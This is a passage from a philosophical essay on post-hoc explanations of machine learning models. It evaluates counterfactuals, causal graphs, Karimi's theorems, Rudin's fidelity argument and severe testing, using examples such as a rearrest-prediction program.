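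The missing information can include evidence of discrimination. Suppose Alex suspects that a bank rejected him because of his race. Most explanation software reports only the smallest changes that would reverse a decision, and a dishonest bank could define "small" so that any change of race counts as larger than a change of income. Race would then never appear in the explanation, even if changing it alone would have reversed the decision.

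Baron's claim that the information is always genuine needs a small correction. Suppose that raising income and changing suburb together reverses a decision, although the model does not use suburb. Baron's definition would still count suburb as part of a cause. The definition should also require that no smaller group of the same changes would reverse the decision.

Baron recommends giving people a complete list of causes alongside the usual counterfactuals. Compiling the list means testing every group of inputs. Six inputs form 63 groups, but the 46 inputs of the pneumonia model form about 70 trillion, and each group has many possible settings. Baron acknowledges that nobody has shown that compiling such a list is feasible. If the model is a short formula, the search is unnecessary, because anyone can see whether the formula contains race.

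An analyst can find out which inputs made a difference to a decision by choosing variables and running the model, and can then record the results in a graph. None of this requires a Pearl-style model of the world. A graph of the world becomes necessary when Mr Jones asks what he should do, because changing one real feature can change others, as Karimi and colleagues showed with loan applicants. White and d'Avila Garcez are right about what one counterfactual omits, but "explain little" seems too harsh if Mr Jones only wanted to know whether another $3,000 would have been enough.

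### Approximations with stated limits

A graph small enough to read will usually simplify what a large model does. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that it can still provide scientific understanding, because scientists learn from models they know to be false in some respects. An explanation of a fitted model is the same kind of simplification, as long as its users state its limits and test it. Oh calls this standard "bounded factivity", meaning truth within acknowledged limits.

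Oh's main example is a study by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who applied explanation methods to models that detect type 2 diabetes in sections of human pancreas. The best model relied less on the insulin-producing beta cells, which are usually linked to the disease, than on other cell types and nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances between fat cells and islets in micrometres and found that they were significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

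The example supports Oh's conclusion, but most of the evidence came from the measurements. The explanations of the model suggested what to measure. Klein and colleagues also suggest that fat cells impair the islets by releasing substances nearby, but this remains a hypothesis because the measured distances are only associated with diabetes.

Oh's second premise is the weaker one. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees that intentional distortions are normal in science, but finds that leading feature importance and counterfactual methods fail as idealisations of this kind. Oh also admits to not defining measurable criteria for "bounds", and without them anyone can call an explanation bounded.

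Suppose a model's prediction is x³ − 3x, and an analyst explains it near x = 0 with the best-fitting straight line.

| Range of x used for the fit | Slope of the line |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2.4 |
| −2.24 to 2.24 | 0 |
| −3 to 3 | 2.4 |

The range alone determines whether the input appears to lower or raise the prediction. Watson complains that popular explanation software does not report the region where its explanation holds or how well the explanation fits there. Someone who offers a causal graph as an approximation should likewise state the range of each variable, the interventions the graph covers and the largest error found in testing it.

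Oh also draws a comparison with human experts, who often construct their reasons for a judgement afterwards but are trusted anyway. But a doctor's good record is a reason to trust her diagnoses, and a much weaker reason to trust her account of how she reached them. Similarly, a model's accuracy is a reason to trust its predictions, but not someone's graph of them.

### Karimi's theorems

The most ambitious argument for causal graphs is that nothing else will do. In March 2026 Amir-Hossein Karimi, the first author of the work on loan applicants, published *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, which presents theorems that the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary for explanation. Karimi starts from six questions that explanations try to answer:

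1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do its internal mechanisms work?
5. Why did it make this decision?
6. Why would the decision have been different for another input?

Write M* for the true causal model and Q(M) for the answer that a causal model M gives to question Q. The argument then takes four lines:

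- An answer to Q is correct and complete if it equals Q(M*).
- M* gives the answer Q(M*) to every question, so M* is sufficient.
- If M differs from M*, at least one of the six questions has Q(M) ≠ Q(M*).
- So every model other than M* gets at least one question wrong, and M* is necessary.

The first line is a definition, and sufficiency follows from it because the true model must agree with itself. The third line is an assumption, which Karimi calls separation, and necessity does little more than restate it. Karimi's proof also goes through the questions one by one and describes how a wrong model could give a different answer, but only the assumption guarantees that it does.

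The assumption can also fail. Let U be Gaussian noise with mean zero, and compare Y = X + U with Y = X − U. Both equations imply the same data, the same effects of every intervention and the same counterfactuals for each individual. To tell them apart, the second question would have to be about the equations themselves. Karimi defends the assumption by pointing out that graphs in the same Markov equivalence class imply different effects for some intervention, but this doesn't apply to two models with the same graph.

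Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and replies that the true causal model sets a target, just as statisticians measure classifiers against the best possible one even though nobody has it. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it gives no new reason to anyone who doubted that explaining a prediction requires the true causal model, because they doubted the definition itself.

Even if one accepts the theorems, they apply only to someone who wants all six answers. In the sleep survey, the chain and the fork give different answers about the effect of better sleep but the same answer about the effect of stress. If one of them is true, an analyst who needs only the effect of stress can use either graph. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) calls the idea of explanation without a purpose the field's most important misconception, and Karimi partly agrees, writing that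 the amount of causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what its user wants.

The six questions also concern two systems. The first two are about the process that produced the data, and the third and fourth are about the fitted model. Yet Karimi cites hidden common causes and reverse causation in the proof as obstacles to answering the third question. Watson points out that these obstacles disappear when a model is fixed, deterministic and open to queries, because an analyst can change the inputs and observe the result.

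The theorems concern the true model, including its equations and noise. They do not solve the main problem with a graph drawn after fitting, which is that the analyst does not know whether the graph is part of that model.

### One graph among many that fit

The first objection to a graph drawn after fitting is that the analyst chose it because it matched predictions that were already known. Other graphs would have matched them as well, so the match is no reason to prefer this one.

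Both premises are often true. Several graphs fit the sleep survey perfectly, and Méloux and colleagues found thousands of perfect explanations for some small networks. The objection succeeds against anyone whose only evidence for a graph is that it fits.

The objection is weaker where the competing graphs have the same implications. All three graphs of the survey are compatible with the model's prediction responding to the stress entry and not to the sleep entry, so an analyst can report this without choosing between them. The objection is also about predictions that are already known. If the graphs imply different results for an intervention that nobody has tried, the analyst can test them by trying it.

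### A graph of something other than the model

An analyst usually draws a graph from knowledge of the world, but the model may compute its predictions in another way. The graph can therefore be entirely correct about the world and still fail to explain the model's predictions.

The question "Why does Jack have this diagnosis?" could be about the model or about Jack's body. His heart rate may be only a stand-in for a biological process that nobody measured, in which case it explains the prediction but not the disease. Watson, like Chen and colleagues, would choose which question to answer based on the explanation's purpose.

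People who use models often prefer explanations about the world. *Sibyl* (2021), a case study with child welfare screeners, found that they mostly wanted accurate information about the case in front of them, in their own terms rather than the model's. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) notes that explanations faithful to the model may be useless to people, while those that people find useful may be only loosely connected to what the model did. It also discusses a tradition that judges explanations by the meaning people take from them. That standard may suit a conversation between a screener and a family, but it doesn't suit an audit, because an analyst could pass by drawing a graph that matches what the auditor already believes.

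A good reply to the objection, though, is that a graph of the world can explain how the model came to be as it is. The hospital's policy on intensive care helps explain why the pneumonia model has a negative score for asthma, since training on records from a hospital with a different policy would probably have produced a different score. This explanation satisfies Woodward's conditions. But it explains the score, not an individual patient's prediction, which the model computes from the score without reference to intensive care. An analyst can answer most of the objection by stating whether the graph explains the score or the prediction.

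### Rudin's argument from fidelity

Rudin (2018) argues against approximate explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writing that "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the model everywhere, people could use it and discard the model. They keep the model because the explanation is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and if users can't tell which cases those are, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

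Rudin's example is a program that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release. Such programs generally use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. A second model could therefore reproduce most of the predictions from race, and a defendant could be wrongly told that the program predicted his arrest because he is black.

Suppose a program predicts a new arrest for anyone with three or more previous arrests. In one racial group, 450 of 500 people have that many, and in another, 50 of 500 do. The rule "the program predicts an arrest for members of the first group" then matches the program's predictions for 900 of the 1,000 people, although the program has no record of anyone's race. The rule fails for the 50 members of the first group with fewer than three previous arrests and the 50 members of the second with three or more. Only these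 100 cases could have revealed that the program doesn't follow the rule.

Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica claimed that COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts, depended on race. ProPublica had approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history. She proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions".

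The claim that an explanation "must be wrong" is too strong for causal graphs. A second model that outputs a prediction for every case will disagree with the original somewhere unless the two are equivalent, but a graph can leave things out without contradicting the model. "The program does not use race" is an incomplete account of the program, but it is exactly true. Under Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction, a small graph can likewise be correct about every intervention it covers. However, a graph whose equations only approximate the model must be wrong somewhere, and most graphs of large models are probably of this kind.

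Rudin would rather avoid the problem by using models that people can read, and argues that they often predict just as well. On the COMPAS data, a model of three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries for each person. Oh objects that a readable model is itself a simplification of the world, so accepting it is like accepting a simplified explanation of a model. This comparison overlooks that a readable model leaves one thing to check against what happens to people, while an opaque model and its explanation leave two, as Rudin notes, and either may be faulty.

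A readable model removes the need only for a graph of how inputs lead to predictions. Anyone can read the asthma score in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, but doctors still had to explain why asthma received that score.

### Whether neat diagrams persuade too easily

People may judge an explanation by how clear it is. A diagram with four arrows is equally clear whether each arrow is based on an experiment or a guess, so people may believe more than the evidence supports.

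Several experiments support the general worry. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to trust explanations too much and rely too heavily on systems that seem transparent, and they demonstrate this in a user study. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. In an experiment that Watson cites, Danish Pruthi and colleagues altered the weights that a discriminatory language model appeared to give to different words, which made the model look fair to the people who examined it.

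*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes deliberate deception from the unintentional kind, which comes from the limits of explanation methods and from human biases. A graph can mislead even the analyst who draws it. Baron distinguishes feeling that one understands from actually understanding, which requires true beliefs about causes, and notes that an explanation may satisfy people just because it is familiar. So a survey in which users call a graph helpful is not evidence that its arrows are right.

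Most of this research concerns other kinds of explanation, so applying its findings to causal graphs requires an inference. The closest evidence is mixed. In 2020, Min Zheng and colleagues found that people could use causal diagrams well for unfamiliar problems, but that causal information could make their decisions worse on everyday topics they already had beliefs about.

The best reply is that this objection applies to how people present graphs and doesn't show that any particular graph is false. Assumptions can be even harder to spot in a written explanation than in a diagram. Analysts can draw doubtful arrows differently from well-supported ones, and print a competing graph beside their own when the data can't distinguish between the two.

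### When a graph was proposed and how it was tested

The timing of a graph drawn after fitting matters mainly because of what it suggests about the testing, though much of the suspicion of such graphs is about the timing itself. Watson takes the relevant standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim had it been false. Mayo calls such a test severe. In statistical terms, it is unlikely to reject a true claim or pass a false one.

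By this standard, checking a graph against the data used to draw it gives almost no evidence for the graph, since it would pass whether or not it was correct. A new test can be severe even if the graph was drawn after fitting. In the adding network, when the neuron held a + b, the b + c graph predicted the right output for only 6.7% of random swaps. Even if someone proposed that false graph long after training, its chance of passing three independent swaps would be about 3 in 10,000.

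Old data can support a new hypothesis if nobody adjusted the hypothesis to fit them. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the difference in 1915 with no quantity tuned to match it, and physicists reasonably counted this as strong evidence for the theory.

The doctors also proposed their explanation of the asthma rule after the model was fitted, but it can be tested. If intensive care explains the asthmatics' lower death rate, the advantage should shrink or disappear in a hospital that does not send them there automatically. If asthmatics catch milder pneumonia, the advantage should persist. Some advantage should also remain if asthmatics seek help sooner, as the doctors suggested, so an analyst would need to record when symptoms began.

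Timing does matter indirectly, because someone who has seen the predictions can try many graphs and report only the one that worked. A graph dated before training cannot have been adjusted to the model's output, but the early date rules out nothing else. An untested graph drawn before training has less support than a later one that has passed several severe tests.

### Three graphs of one program

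The rearrest program from Rudin's argument illustrates the difference. It predicts an arrest for anyone with three or more previous arrests. Suppose three analysts can run the program but can't read its code. Each has the same 1,000 records, which list age, race, previous arrests and the program's prediction.

The first analyst draws an arrow between every pair of variables, all pointing forward in time and towards the prediction, and estimates the probabilities from the records. This graph is complete, so it would have fitted any other records equally well, and the analyst has not used it to predict anything new. So far, it only redescribes the data in causal notation without explaining anything.

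The second analyst draws a single arrow from race to the prediction and notes that predicting from race alone matches the program's output for 90% of the people. The analyst then checks another 1,000 records and finds a 90% match there too, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. A chance pattern would have failed this test, and the analyst can now forecast the program's output for new people from the same population. The graph is still wrong about how the program works. Changing an entry from five previous arrests to one changes the program's prediction, but the graph implies that it should not.

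The second graph may be partly true. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, race does influence the predictions through previous arrests, and a better graph would be race → previous arrests → prediction. Establishing this influence requires evidence about policing, which held-out records of the program's output do not contain.

The third analyst suspects that only previous arrests matter and that the prediction switches at three. Before running the program again, the analyst invents 200 people, choosing their ages, races and previous arrests at random from stated ranges, and writes down what the program should predict for each. Many of the combinations, such as teenagers with 15 previous arrests, don't appear in the records. The program's predictions match all 200 that the analyst wrote down. With 95% confidence, the graph is wrong for no more than about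 1.5% of the combinations in those ranges.

Only the third graph explains why the program predicts a new arrest for a man with five previous arrests. It shows that the program would not have made this prediction if he had had fewer than three. Like the other analysts, this one drew the graph after fitting, but tested it on interventions whose results could have contradicted it. The graph doesn't show whether being arrested makes people more likely to offend, and the 200 tests could have missed a special rule for a few unusual combinations of inputs.
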